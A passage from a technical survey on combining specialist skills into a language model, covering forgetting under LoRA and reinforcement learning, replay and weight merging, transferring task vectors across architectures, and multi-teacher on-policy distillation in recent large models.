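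| Training data | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA | Old skills, full | Old skills, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Programming questions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics questions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The LoRA scores are for rank 256 unless the table gives another rank. The new-skill scores are each method's best, and the old-skill scores may come from a different length of training.

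Trained on raw code, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score full fine-tuning reached after 4 billion, but it scored 7 points higher on the old skills. Trained on the programming questions, the rank-64 adapter that protected old skills so well was weaker at programming, scoring 41.7 on HumanEval after four passes through the data. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning in programming and still lost less of the old skills.

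For mathematics, LoRA had little or no advantage over full fine-tuning. It forgot almost as much, and when trained on the web pages it learned far less. Biderman and colleagues therefore hesitate to claim that LoRA offers a fundamentally better trade-off. Programming caused more forgetting than mathematics under either method.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked in the weights for the cause of LoRA's forgetting. They used singular value decomposition to compare the directions in each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the existing strong directions, while LoRA added what they call *intruder dimensions*, strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones. On Llama-2-7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256 but not at rank 2,048.

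The number of intruder dimensions correlated strongly with forgetting in RoBERTa, a small text classifier (rank correlation 0.97), and less strongly in Llama-2-7B (0.59). To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B and cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Forgetting fell by a third, while accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%.

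This is good evidence that the intruders do harm. But shrinking an intruder also moves the weights back towards the base model, which tends to reduce forgetting, so some of the benefit may not depend on which direction was shrunk. LoRA's protection against forgetting depends on the settings. At high learning rates, adapters on RoBERTa developed many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

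### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In 2025, researchers turned from which weights to train to how to train them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 assistant on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. As the new skill improved, scores on six benchmarks of existing skills stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics.

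The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less than supervised training does. Suppose the base model solves a programming exercise with a loop 50% of the time, solves it with recursion 40% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 10%. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts and rewards the correct ones, so both solutions become more common. Supervised training on solutions from a teacher that always uses recursion nearly eliminates the loop, even though the loop was correct.

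| | Loop | Recursion | Wrong | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.14 |
| After supervised training | 1% | 98% | 1% | 1.83 |

*KL divergence* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible answer, we divide the base model's probability by the new model's, take the logarithm, and multiply by the base model's probability. We then add up the results. In this invented example, both trained models are right 99% of the time, but one is about 13 times as far from the base as the other.

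Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task's inputs predicts forgetting on the old tasks. In a small experiment with images of digits, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models it explained 71%.

For the digit experiment, they also constructed supervised labels to keep KL divergence as low as possible. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that supervised training itself isn't the problem. They say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages unrelated skills.

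Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a larger difference. They trained two versions of the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems alone. The supervised version imitated correct solutions written by a larger Qwen3 model, and the other learned by reinforcement. The last column averages four tests that need little reasoning, including the instruction-following test.

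| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Tests with little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 29.7 | 69.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised | 49.8 | 21.9 | 42.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement | 53.8 | 40.6 | 70.0 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics even improved coding. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to larger shifts in the supervised model's output probabilities and internal representations. The evidence from the representations is weak, though, because on the tests that require little reasoning, the measured internal shift was nearly the same for both models (38.2 and 36.9), while their scores were 32 points apart.

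The collapse in the supervised model's scores may also overstate how much it forgot. It scored 2.3% on a test of spotting false statements, which suggests that many of its answers were marked wrong because of their format. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned the same base model on worked reasoning, and the model's score on a version of that test rose from 54.7% to 76.0%. Its instruction-following score still fell from 64.2% to 54.3%.

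### Replications and objections from 2026

Some later work supports the difference. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found negligible loss of instruction following in a family of reasoning models after further reinforcement learning. But when *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained image-and-text models on a series of tasks, both methods caused severe forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused little forgetting in models that control robots, but only in combination with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

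Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that earlier comparisons used poor settings for supervised training. Developers usually pick the settings that score best on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on the old skills. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so that reduction is one question. They used the same 97 questions to choose the settings and to report the result.

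*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reported that supervised training with a low learning rate causes less forgetting but can't reach the same score on the new task, even with more training. Joshi and colleagues directly contradict this. They retrained Llama-3.1-8B on the task that caused the most forgetting in that paper, a general-knowledge test. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task and lost essentially none of the old skills.

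This weakens the claim that supervised training must cause forgetting, but it doesn't fully answer Shenfeld and colleagues, who also tried many settings. A low learning rate isn't always safer, either. In the Qwen3 experiments from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, one pass through the data at a fifth of the learning rate left the model worse at competition mathematics (28.7% against 44.3%) and at following instructions (40.5% against 54.3%).

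Forgetting also depends on the training text. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces it to tokens where the model confidently predicts something else. Such tokens are common in a teacher's text but rare in the model's own, and leaving them out of training nearly eliminated the forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on solutions written by a Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3. A company that trains its assistant on a specialist model's answers can therefore expect more forgetting if the two models write very differently.

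### What the remedies cost

**Replay** mixes old material into the new training data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that a mix containing just 1% pretraining data was enough to reduce forgetting considerably. Replay also need not slow learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then Spanish, and found that replay allowed a high learning rate without the forgetting that such a rate usually causes.

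The right material is hard to find because few developers publish their pretraining data. Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, had to approximate that data when they taught Mistral-7B Bulgarian. They compared plain English web text with a broader mix of web text, Wikipedia, code and instructions. The table also includes their merging method, Branch-and-Merge.

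| Mistral-7B | Bulgarian tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.1 | 59.8 |
| Web text as replay | 43.7 | 51.4 |
| Web text, with Branch-and-Merge | 46.2 | 54.5 |
| Broad mix as replay | 52.2 | 62.0 |
| Broad mix, with Branch-and-Merge | 52.1 | 63.7 |

When trained on web text alone, the model forgot so much that it barely improved even on the Bulgarian tests, many of which require mathematics or general knowledge. The broad mix made a much larger difference than merging did. But the mix also contained mathematics exercises and other instructions, so the higher scores partly reflect new learning.

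**Staying close to the base** means limiting how much training can change the model. A developer can lower the learning rate or penalise changes to the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added such a penalty to LoRA and preserved about 4 points more of the old skills, but stronger penalties made the model learn less, or learn more slowly. When *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation* (2025) trained a model to label parts of speech, the only learning rate that avoided severe forgetting was too low for the model to learn the task.

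**Averaging back towards the base** happens after training. The developer mixes the two sets of weights in some proportion *c*:

(1 − c) × θ(base) + c × θ(tuned) = θ(base) + cτ

This is task arithmetic with a merge coefficient below 1. It can remove most of the forgetting while keeping most of the gain, as an idealised case shows. Suppose the error on old tasks is lowest at the base model, the error on the new task is lowest at the tuned model, and each rises with the square of the distance from its lowest point. With a coefficient of 0.5, the merged model keeps a quarter of the forgetting and loses a quarter of the gain. Real errors needn't follow these curves, but Cohere restored skill with long texts by averaging specialists with their starting model, which fits the pattern.

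Branch-and-Merge, from Alexandrov and colleagues, is a variation on this idea. It trains two copies of the model on different slices of the data, averages them, and continues training from the average. Averaging keeps the changes that both copies learned and partly cancels the random differences between them. The model ends up closer to the base than it would after ordinary training, even though the base isn't included in the average.

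Merging changed Llama-3-8B's weights about two-thirds as much as ordinary training did. Bulgarian scores rose from 53.1 to 53.4, and English scores from 64.8 to 66.2. Halving the learning rate instead changed the weights about as much as merging did, and gave scores of 52.6 in Bulgarian and 65.1 in English. The models from the two approaches predicted text almost equally well in both languages, and by that measure both learned slightly less Bulgarian than the model trained the ordinary way. Merging therefore has a small advantage on the benchmarks, but a lower learning rate gets much of the benefit with less work.

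Alexandrov and colleagues found that larger weight changes went with more forgetting, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found that weight changes predicted forgetting poorly. The results may differ because Alexandrov and colleagues compared similar training runs on similar data, while Shenfeld and colleagues compared different kinds of training, which can change a model's behaviour by different amounts even when the weights change equally.

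### Absorbing one skill after another

LoRA's advantage after absorbing one skill can turn into a disadvantage after several. This matters to a company that absorbs a coding model this year and may want a legal one next year. Shuttleworth and colleagues simulated this by training RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, adding the LoRA adapter to the weights after each task and starting a new one. LoRA and full fine-tuning performed equally well at first, but the LoRA models then lost their earlier skills much faster, especially at low ranks. Each adapter had left its own intruder dimensions in the weights.

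Careful training settings also help. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings, it reached 64.3% on tool use but forgot most of its chemistry. A lower learning rate and smaller batches in the second stage let it learn tool use and keep its chemistry. This sequence had only two tasks, however, and small losses could still add up over a longer one.

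Repeated merging has a similar problem, even without training. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging* (2026) describes how later updates tend to overshadow earlier ones. If a developer averages the current model equally with each new specialist, then after five specialists the latest contributes half of the combined change, while the first two contribute only a sixteenth each. Giving the second specialist a weight of one half when it is merged, the third a weight of one third, and so on would leave all five with equal shares, but each would be as diluted as in a plain average of five.

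Adding every task vector in full avoids this dilution, but the total change keeps growing. Five equally long task vectors at right angles add up to a change 2.2 times as long as one of them. Lee and colleagues found that large changes predict collapse. *BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging models that act as agents, points out that damage can also build up because each merged model is the starting point for the next merge.

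A company that expects to absorb several skills should therefore keep the original base model and every specialist or adapter. It can then rebuild the generalist from the base each time it adds a skill, and retest all the old skills before replacing the previous version. Shuttleworth and colleagues see their results as a reason to keep adapters separate rather than combine them.

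## Can a skill be taken from a model with a different base or architecture?

Suppose the best coding model our company can download was built on a different base model from the company's assistant. The company can't simply add the coding task vector to the assistant, because separately trained networks can store the same units in different orders.

A network with two hidden units shows the problem. Its inputs are the numbers of brackets and quotation marks in a line of code. Each hidden unit passes on one of these counts, and the network multiplies each count by an output weight and adds the results. Two such networks, bases A and B, have the same units in opposite order.

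| Model | Unit 1 counts | Output weight 1 | Unit 2 counts | Output weight 2 | Output for one bracket | Output for one quotation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | brackets | 2 | quotation marks | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Base B | quotation marks | 5 | brackets | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of A and B | half of each | 3.5 | half of each | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Specialist from A | brackets | 3 | quotation marks | 5 | 3 | 5 |
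| B plus A's task vector | quotation marks | 6 | brackets | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B plus reordered task vector | quotation marks | 5 | brackets | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Bases A and B always give the same output, but their average cannot distinguish brackets from quotation marks. Fine-tuning A to give brackets more weight raised its output weight 1. In B, that weight applies to quotation marks, so adding the task vector changes how B handles quotation marks instead of brackets. Swapping the task vector's entries to match B before adding it makes the transfer exact.

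Real networks have far more possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3,498 orders for a small network with three layers of 512 units, all computing the same function.

### Matching the hidden units

Git Re-Basin looks for the order of one model's units that best matches the other's. It can run the same inputs through both models and pair the units that respond alike, or it can pair units with similar weights, which requires no data. A computer can easily pair the units of one layer, but reordering them also rearranges the weights that lead into the next layer. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known. They therefore improve the order one layer at a time until it stops changing, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Learning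 the order by gradient descent gave slightly better matches but took much more computation.

A good match has a low *loss barrier*, which is how far the loss rises above the two models' average along the straight line between their weights. Matching removed the barrier entirely for networks that read handwritten digits. For ResNets (a common type of image network) trained on small photos, it did so only when the networks had many units per layer. On ImageNet, it removed 67% of the barrier. In another test, two networks trained on different mixtures of the same 100 classes merged into one with a lower loss than either, but not a higher accuracy.

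None of these main experiments used a transformer. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) describes two obstacles to matching units in transformers. An attention layer has several heads that work separately, and a method that treats the layer as one matrix can move units from one head into another, which changes what the layer computes. A transformer also adds each layer's input to its output. If the matching puts the input and the output in different orders, the sum combines unrelated units.

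TransFusion first pairs whole attention heads by their singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units. It then reorders units only within each pair of heads and gives both sides of every sum the same order. But reordering works only if the two models have the same width, since it can't turn 2,048 units into 4,096.

### Carrying a task vector to a new release

TransFusion is for developers who fine-tuned a model before a better version of its base came out. Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on two CLIP models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Adding the old task vectors directly to the new base lowered accuracy on all four image tasks, by up to 22 points. Transferring them with TransFusion raised accuracy by 0.2 to 5 points. The largest gain was on satellite images, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the new base (49%) and the old fine-tuned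 model (more than 95%).

Later methods use rotation instead of reordering, so a unit can match a combination of units in the other model rather than exactly one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that rotation better describes how models differ. Two CLIP models with different pretraining organised the same images in similar ways, but their raw activations had almost nothing in common until a rotation aligned them.

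To find the rotations, the developer runs a small set of example inputs through both base models. For each layer, one rotation R₁ translates the source model's inputs into the target's terms, and another, R₂, does the same for the outputs. The transferred task vector is

τ(target) = R₂ᵀ τ(source) R₁

From right to left, R₁ converts the target's input into the source's representation, the old task vector computes the change, and R₂ᵀ converts that change into the target's representation. The method also works between models of different widths, in which case R₁ and R₂ are rectangular.

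*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2026) presents Theseus, which computes both rotations from activations. Son and colleagues' BiCo computes R₂ from gradients, which requires labelled examples. Each training step changes a weight matrix by the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, so they argue that the input side of the task vector should be matched using activations and the output side using gradients. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes GradFix, which keeps a change to a weight only if the target model's own gradient would move that weight in the same direction. It uses no rotations.

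### How much of the gain survives?

The table shows how much of the fine-tuning gain each method carried over, where the gain is the gap between the target base and its own fine-tuned version. The figures are averages over the eight image tasks from the early task-arithmetic experiments. Ariadne is a newer method explained below.

| Target model | Method | Inventors' own test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
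| Same architecture, other pretraining data | TransFusion | 4% | 5% |
| | GradFix | 41% | 28% |
| | Theseus | 42% | 22% |
| | BiCo | 58% | – |
| Wider | Theseus | 34% | 11% |
| | BiCo | 54% | – |
| Wider and deeper | Theseus | 32% | 8% |
| | BiCo | 47% | 15% |
| | Ariadne | 52% | – |

(Son and colleagues print a base average of 70.29 for the deeper model, but their eight scores average 72.96. The 47% uses the second figure.)

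GradFix, Theseus and BiCo all did worse when others retested them for comparison with a newer method. Differences in set-up explain part of the drop. On the wider model, the Theseus paper used up to 1,600 images to find the rotations, while Son and colleagues used 100. The Theseus paper also tuned the merge coefficient for each task, which Son and colleagues didn't. But Theseus kept 25% in the original paper's test with only 160 images, so the number of images can't explain the whole drop to 11%. The 50% or so that BiCo and Ariadne report may also shrink when others repeat the tests.

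Even a partial transfer can reduce the training a model needs. Rinaldi and colleagues used Theseus to set a model's starting weights before ordinary fine-tuning. After 50 training steps, the model performed as well as one trained for 150 steps from the unmodified base.

### Copying the effect instead of the weights

Ariadne, published in October 2026 by Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, doesn't move the task vector at all. It measures what fine-tuning did to the source model's activations and computes new weight changes that have the same effect in the target:

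1. Run example inputs through the source base, the source specialist and the target base.
2. Pair each block of layers in the target with the source block at the same relative depth.
3. Find the rotation that lines up the two base models' activations at that point.
4. Subtract the source base's activations from the specialist's, and rotate the difference into the target's terms.
5. Use ridge regression, which DUME used to compute a router, to find the change to one feed-forward matrix that best produces this difference.

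Transferring one task to the larger CLIP model took 53 seconds, compared with more than half an hour for Theseus or BiCo. Using a random rotation in step 3 removed almost all of the gain, so the match between the models is essential. The pairing in step 2 can be rough. Shifting every pair by one block lowered the score by 0.2 to 2.2 points, while reversing the order lowered it by more than 7.

A transfer can't undo the damage of a bad merge. Rinaldi and colleagues merged all eight source specialists, then transferred the result to the larger model. The transfer kept 25% of the gain when they merged with task singular vectors, but only 9% when they used task arithmetic.

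The language-model results depend heavily on the skill. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion weights scored 25.4 and its fine-tuned version scored 43.8. Copying the effect of fine-tuning from the 0.5-billion-weight model raised the base model's score to 43.5, which achieved 98% of that gain. Copying from the larger model to the smaller one achieved 89% of the gain from fine-tuning.

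Mathematics hardly transferred. Adding the effect of Qwen2.5-Math, which has 1.5 billion weights, raised the 3-billion base's GSM8K score from 73.9 to 75.1. That base had little to gain, because the mathematics specialist itself scored only 76.3. The 0.5-billion base had much more to gain, but it rose only from 33.2 to 34.2. Rinaldi and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity. Another possible reason is that following instructions mostly draws on abilities the base already has, while solving problems requires new ones. If so, coding would probably behave more like mathematics, but none of these experiments tested it.

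In all of these language tests, the source and target also came from the same model family. Ariadne compares activations token by token, which is harder when two models split text into tokens differently. Ariadne is therefore still unproven for transferring skills between models from different families, such as a Qwen coding model and a Llama assistant.

### Adapters across model families

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) transferred LoRA adapters among Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, without any data or training. It uses singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions in both models' weight matrices, fits a linear map from the source's directions to the target's, and projects the adapter onto the aligned directions. The transfer takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

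A linear map can always turn one set of independent directions into another set of the same size, whatever the two models have learned. The perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the strongest direction in a Qwen matrix does the same job as the strongest direction in a Llama matrix.

The results are also inconclusive. Xia and colleagues report an average relative gain over the base models of 0.85% for transferred adapters and 0.98% for adapters trained directly on the target, and conclude that the two are close. But the sixteen results they list for each kind average 0.67% and 1.32%, so by those figures the transferred adapters gained only about half as much. Two of the sixteen transfers account for 80% of the total gain from transfer, and thirteen changed the score by less than half a percent. The tests were multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, on which even direct training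 barely helped. A useful test would need an adapter that makes a large difference before it is transferred.

Xia and colleagues also describe an older alternative, Trans-LoRA. It uses the source model and its adapter to generate synthetic examples, then trains a new adapter for the target model on them. This works across model families, but it takes about as long as training the original adapter did.

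### Connecting two frozen models

CALM, introduced in *LLM Augmented LLMs* (2024), leaves the weights of both models unchanged and trains new connections between them. At certain layers, these connections use *cross-attention* to find the information in the specialist's internal states that is most relevant to the generalist's current state, then add it to that state. Because the connections learn to translate between the two models, the models' units don't need to match in number or order. The paper reports significant gains in translation for languages with little data, in reasoning, and in explaining and generating code.

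Training adjusts only the connections between the two models, using examples that require both models' abilities. If the generalist's layers are 4,096 units wide and the specialist's are 2,048, one connection built like an ordinary attention layer has about 50 million weights. Eight connections would have about 400 million weights, which is 5% of the number in an 8-billion-weight model.

The specialist has to stay in memory and run whenever the assistant uses it, so CALM isn't absorption in the sense used here. Our company could still use CALM to avoid paying for each call if it has a downloadable coding model and enough hardware to run both models. The assistant's weights stay frozen, so switching off the connections restores its old behaviour exactly.

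### Learning from several models' probabilities

FuseLLM, from *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models* (2024), produces a single model that runs alone. The developer runs several source models on the same text, records the probability each gives to every possible next token, combines these into one target, and trains the generalist to match it. This is distillation with several teachers, and the models can have different architectures.

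Models with different tokenizers are harder to combine. One model might treat "function" as a single token while another splits it into "func" and "tion", so their probabilities apply to different tokens. The developer has to align the tokens before combining the probabilities. *FuseChat* (2024), a follow-up for chat models of different sizes, simplifies this by choosing one model as a pivot and fusing it with each of the others separately. The resulting models have the same structure and size, so the developer can then merge their weights.

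Both papers call the training lightweight, but they are comparing it with pretraining. The generalist still needs continued training, and every source model has to process the training text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the probabilities for a billion tokens of text would take 64 terabytes for each source model, unless the developer keeps only the highest probabilities at each position.

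### What remains when the specialist is closed?

The specialist that our company now pays for sits behind an interface that returns only text. This rules out nearly everything above.

| Method | Needed from the specialist | What the developer trains |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion, GradFix, Theseus, BiCo, Ariadne | Its weights and its base model's weights | Nothing |
| Cross-LoRA | Its adapter and its base model's weights | Nothing |
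| CALM | Its weights, for as long as the assistant uses it | The connections |
| FuseLLM | Its probabilities for each token | The generalist |
| Fine-tuning on its answers | Text | An adapter or the whole generalist |

The company also can't use on-policy distillation in its usual form, because the teacher would have to score each of the student's tokens. It can only collect the specialist's answers and train on them, if its contract allows this. It may already have many answers from the programming requests it has forwarded. It can also run the programs in those answers and discard the ones that fail.

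The cheapest way to use these answers is to train a LoRA adapter on the assistant and load it only for programming requests. The company could also fine-tune a full copy of the assistant. Either way, the coding specialist is built on the company's own base, so the mismatch between bases no longer matters. The company can average the fine-tuned copy with the original assistant to reduce forgetting, merge it with other specialists from the same base, or turn its feed-forward layers into an expert. Merging can then combine what the company's models learned from the answers, but it can't recover any skill they didn't learn.

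## When do developers distil specialists instead of merging their weights?

A developer that trains its own specialists has none of these access problems, because it starts them all from one model, keeps their weights and can read every probability they compute. Cohere merged its specialists in this situation, but in 2026 several developers of very large models distilled theirs into a single student. Distillation takes far more computation than merging, so it makes sense only if merging would lose a lot of skill. The best results so far come from using both merging and distillation.

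### One student, several teachers

*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* trains the student on its own answers, with the specialists as teachers. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts.
2. The domain of each prompt determines its teacher, so a programming prompt goes to the coding specialist.
3. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token.
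4. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The loss at one position is

loss = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's. This is a KL divergence weighted by the student's probabilities, which researchers call the *reverse* KL. The training algorithm averages it over positions and prompts.

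Suppose the student has written "for i in" at the start of a Python loop. The right next token is "range", but the student often writes "len", which causes an error because Python can't loop over a single number. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Next token | Student | Coding teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 50% | 90% | −0.29 |
| len | 40% | 5% | +0.83 |
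| anything else | 10% | 5% | +0.07 |
| Total | | | 0.61 |

The update makes "range" more likely and "len" less likely, whichever one the student wrote. If it wrote "len", the teacher also scores everything that follows, so the student learns how to continue after its own mistake. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers teaches this poorly, because those answers rarely contain that mistake.

One version of the loss saves compute by using only the token the student generated. Its signal is ln(q/p), which in the example is +0.59 if the student generated "range" and −2.08 if it generated "len". The average over many samples is correct, but each sample is a noisy estimate.

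### DeepSeek-V4, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3

DeepSeek (2026) used this method to build both versions of DeepSeek-V4. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describe similar pipelines. All three models are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Weights | Active per token | Teachers | How the teachers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | More than ten | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
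| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | Twelve | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning |
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | Seven | Six by reinforcement learning, one by supervised fine-tuning |

DeepSeek finished training its previous model, V3.2, with a round of reinforcement learning on many domains at once. For V4, it replaced that round entirely with distillation. DeepSeek says it made the change because matching the teachers' probabilities avoids the performance loss that weight merging and mixed reinforcement learning often cause. It presents this as a general observation rather than a measurement on its own specialists.

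Upstage's twelve specialists cover reasoning, tool use, and preferences such as safety and knowing when not to answer. Upstage wanted to combine them without improving one skill at the expense of another. It rejected fine-tuning on the specialists' answers because the student would get no guidance once its own mistakes had led it into situations the specialists never reach. Motif Technologies says more generally that it wanted to combine complementary skills in one model. Its seventh teacher, the one not trained with reinforcement learning, specialises in software engineering.

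We can't easily judge how much of each specialist's skill survived, because all three developers compare their finished models with other companies' models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.8. We would need the score of DeepSeek's own coding specialist to calculate how much skill the final model kept. Upstage reports that its training loss fell steadily and that the student's outputs stayed varied. These are signs of healthy training, but a student can show both and still fall short of its teachers.

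Distillation takes a lot of computation because every update requires new answers from the student, a pass through a teacher for each answer, and a change to the student's weights. DeepSeek computes the loss over the whole vocabulary because it found that the single-token version often makes training unstable. To avoid storing the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, it stores only the teacher's last hidden state and recomputes the probabilities when needed. In a model with Solar Open 2's dimensions (a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and layers 4,096 units wide), the hidden state contains 48 times fewer numbers. DeepSeek also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in a chip's memory at a time.

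Upstage saves computation in another way, by using only one attempt per prompt during distillation. The kind of reinforcement learning that trained its specialists compares a group of attempts at the same prompt, but Upstage doesn't reward correct answers during distillation, so one attempt is enough. This leaves the student little chance of surpassing its teachers, which Upstage accepts because it only wants to match them. These savings are relative, so we can't work out from them how many GPU-hours either company spent.

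Other developers have made similar choices. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 as examples, and notes that MiMo's training can add rewards for correct answers. Reflection AI also used on-policy distillation to combine the specialists behind Beam, a model with 501 billion weights, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

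### Merging as a starting point

Developers that distil their specialists still use merging. Upstage found that Solar Open 2 got slightly worse during the last stage of pretraining, which taught it to handle long texts. Upstage averaged four versions of the model saved along the way, and the result was better than any single version. In the second half of 2026, three papers proposed merging the specialists themselves and using the merged model as the student.

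In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base on general reasoning, then trained five specialists from that shared model. The medical, legal and tool-use specialists learned from worked examples, and the finance and instruction-following specialists by reinforcement. The last column shows what share of the gap between the shared model and the specialist the student closed, averaged across the domains.

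| Model | Medical | Law | Finance | Instructions | Tool use | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 69.5 | 61.8 | 59.1 | 24.9 | 5.3 | 0% |
| Specialists | 80.7 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 59.4 | 66.7 | 100% |
| Distillation from the shared model | 69.1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 56.9 | 7.9 | 42.8% |
| Equal merge, then distillation | 72.7 | 67.6 | 74.7 | 53.6 | 11.4 | 53.8% |
| Supervised warm-up, then distillation | 73.9 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 53.4 | 31.6 | 59.0% |
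| Repeated merging during distillation | 76.6 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 57.8 | 69.3 | 86.9% |

Without merging, the student nearly matched the finance and instruction-following specialists but learned almost nothing from the tool-use specialist. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how the specialists were trained. But each specialist also had its own domain, so some of these skills may be harder to transfer.

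One equal merge before distillation helped less than a supervised warm-up on the specialists' answers. The method that worked best keeps merging throughout training. It starts from the equal merge and tests the student on validation questions every 25 updates. If the student has closed 60% or less of the gap in some domain, the developer adds 0.3 times the task vector of that domain's specialist to the student's weights and continues distilling. More than half of this method's improvement over a single equal merge comes from tool use.

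The order of merging and distillation also matters. When Kim and colleagues added the same total amount of each task vector at the start, the student closed 79.0% of the gap after distillation. When they distilled from the shared model first and added the task vectors afterwards, it closed only 23.3%, less than a student distilled without any merging. Distillation can evidently repair the damage that merging causes, but not when the merge comes last.

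A student's score before distillation predicted its score afterwards poorly. In one comparison, the warmed-up student was better at tool use than a merged student before distillation but worse after it. Kim and colleagues also had the teachers finish answers that different students had begun. The teachers did better when the merged student had begun the answer, even when that student scored no higher on its own. The merged student's mistakes may therefore be easier for the teachers to correct.

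In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested merging on five specialists for images and text, all trained from a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. The specialists cover scientific reasoning, documents, computer screens, understanding physical surroundings, and general questions about pictures. Using the best specialist in each domain would give an average score of 70.9 across 19 tests.

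| Starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| One model fine-tuned on all five domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Equal merge | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with tuned coefficients | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Document specialist alone | 68.4 | 69.7 |

Before any distillation, the equal merge scored as high as the base model did after 200 updates. When each was distilled for 50 updates, the student that started from the merge was still 3.3 points ahead of the one that started from the base model. Tuning the merge coefficients made no difference to the final score, so a developer who plans to distil anyway can skip it.

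The last row weakens the case for merging in particular. The document specialist had trained on all five domains before it specialised, and was almost as good a starting point as the merge. The student may only need to start with some skill in every domain, which merging provides with little compute.

### When the specialists have drifted far apart

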